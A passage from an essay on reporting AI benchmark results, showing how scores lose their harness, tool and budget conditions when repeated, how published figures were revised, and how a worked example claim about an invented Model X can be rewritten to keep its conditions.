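A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers templates for describing datasets and models. NIST intends to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard. The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, and leaves whole systems to future work because methods for documenting them are less mature. That limit is sensible for a first standard, but readers could not use a description of the model alone to explain the difference between ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, because both scores came from the same model in different systems.

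### How a published result loses its conditions

Even a fully reported result can lose its conditions when other people repeat it. ARC Prize published Astra's scores in both harnesses on launch day, but the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes one number from each harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledged that it had printed this comparison in its launch coverage without mentioning the harnesses. A follow-up article made the same mistake when it described Astra as equal to humans.

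Both numbers were accurate, and ARC Prize had labelled them. The error arose because headlines and leaderboards usually have room for only a model, a benchmark and a score. Someone who sees only those three items has no reason to suspect that two scores on the same benchmark came from different set-ups.

Reuel and colleagues try to prevent this by attaching more detail to each score. Their tool traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH to a particular version of the benchmark, a group of problems within it and a metric. This breakdown leaves out the harness, so Astra's two scores could still appear under the same heading. Readers would have to rely on a separate warning about differences in set-up, which can work only if the database includes both results and the settings used for each.

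The original source can also change. TNW reports that the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five results had changed after publication. They included these three:

| Result | First published | Later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% |

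The new ExploitBench score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not offer to customers, and OpenAI told *Fortune* that it might restore the old score. OpenAI had also given journalists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% before launch, but the live page listed 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched settings.

Anka Reuel, a lead author on *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test, a detail STREAM would require even at its minimum level. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered the more innocent explanation that companies are often still settling the model version, harness and grading in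 the last hours before a launch.

The edits alone cannot show which explanation is right, and some of them raised competitors' scores. Chen proposes that a company revising a published figure should state what changed, which would help in either case. Without such a note, anyone who copied the hallucination rate while the page showed 2% cannot know that OpenAI no longer supports that number.

Conditions can disappear from charts as well. Someone who shares only the trend line from METR's time-horizon chart leaves out the confidence intervals and the kind of tasks the trend is based on.

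### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A prompting or fine-tuning method may be commercially valuable, and a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results that help customers choose a model can also help malicious actors.

STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement about them. Developers can also redact part of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, and still show its difficulty.

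Private disclosure works better for some readers than for others. A regulator may need only a trustworthy expert's confirmation that the elicitation was thorough. A forecaster who wants to compare this year's score with last year's needs to know the actual budget and tools, which a general assurance of good practice would not provide. The statement should therefore list what the third party examined. Many of the conditions forecasters need are not sensitive. For example, an attacker would probably not benefit from learning that a test had 200 questions or that the model had no web search.

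A more general objection is that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, as Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge, though good records can save time later. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden low by asking mainly for information that a careful evaluator already has. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough.

Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms that people must fill in by hand, because few developers have adopted them. Their solution is to extract the information automatically. This approach is limited, as the 96.5% figure shows, because software can't extract a setting that nobody recorded. The easiest remedy is probably for the testing software to save the model version, token limit, tools and harness version with every score.

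The objection that readers skip long lists of caveats is harder to answer, because the obvious way to fix a missing condition is to add it to the list, which makes the list longer. *Evaluation Cards* has a summary view for policymakers that shows only one "main caveat" for each benchmark. But that caveat applies to the benchmark as a whole, and the condition that matters most may be specific to one run.

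A better method is to rank conditions by how much they change the result. Take the invented Model X and its 100 engineering problems. Suppose the second team, which gave X a Python interpreter, repeats its test several times, changing one condition each time:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| As reported, with Python and 50,000 tokens per problem | 85 |
| Without Python | 60 |
| With 10,000 tokens per problem | 74 |
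| With the first prompt the team tried | 80 |
| With a different temperature | 84 |
| The reported set-up again | 83 |

Python changed the score by 25 points, the token limit by 11 and the prompt by 5. The temperature changed it by one point, less than the two-point difference between runs with the same settings. A short claim should therefore mention Python first and the token limit second, while the temperature can go in an appendix.

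STREAM's criterion on other set-ups covers much of the evidence needed for such a ranking. However, changing one condition at a time can miss interactions. For example, reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's results in one harness but hardly affected them in the other. A team also cannot rank a condition that nobody has varied. If fine-tuning might help but the team has not tried it, the team should list it as an exclusion in the claim and give the likely direction of its effect.

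### Rewriting a claim

The second team's result might first reach the public as "X can do engineering calculations." Each addition below supplies something that readers could not have learned from the version before it:

| What the team adds | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model version, test and score | "The May 2026 version of X solved 85 of the 100 problems in Y." |
| Tools | "It had a Python interpreter but no internet access. Without Python, it solved 60." |
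| Elicitation | "We tuned the prompt on 20 other problems." |
| Budget | "X had one attempt and 50,000 tokens per problem." |
| Scoring | "A program accepted final answers within 1% of the correct value." |
| Exclusions and direction of error | "We did not try fine-tuning or repeated attempts, so X's best score on Y is probably higher." |

The last line has to specify "on Y" because whether the score errs high or low depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The score probably understates how well X could do on these 100 problems, but it may overstate how well X would do in an engineering office, where nobody has already turned the work into clear questions with checkable answers.

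All six additions together are too long for a news story or a slide, so the team also needs a version that other people can copy whole:

> "X (May 2026) solved 85% of Y's problems with Python and 60% without, using a tuned prompt, one attempt and 50,000 tokens per problem. A program checked the final answers. We did not fine-tune X, so its best score is probably higher."

This short version is 40 words long, and the full report can add the harness version, the temperature and the results of the other runs. The order of the short version matters because editors often cut from the end. If they keep only the first 13 words, readers will still know that the score depends heavily on a tool.
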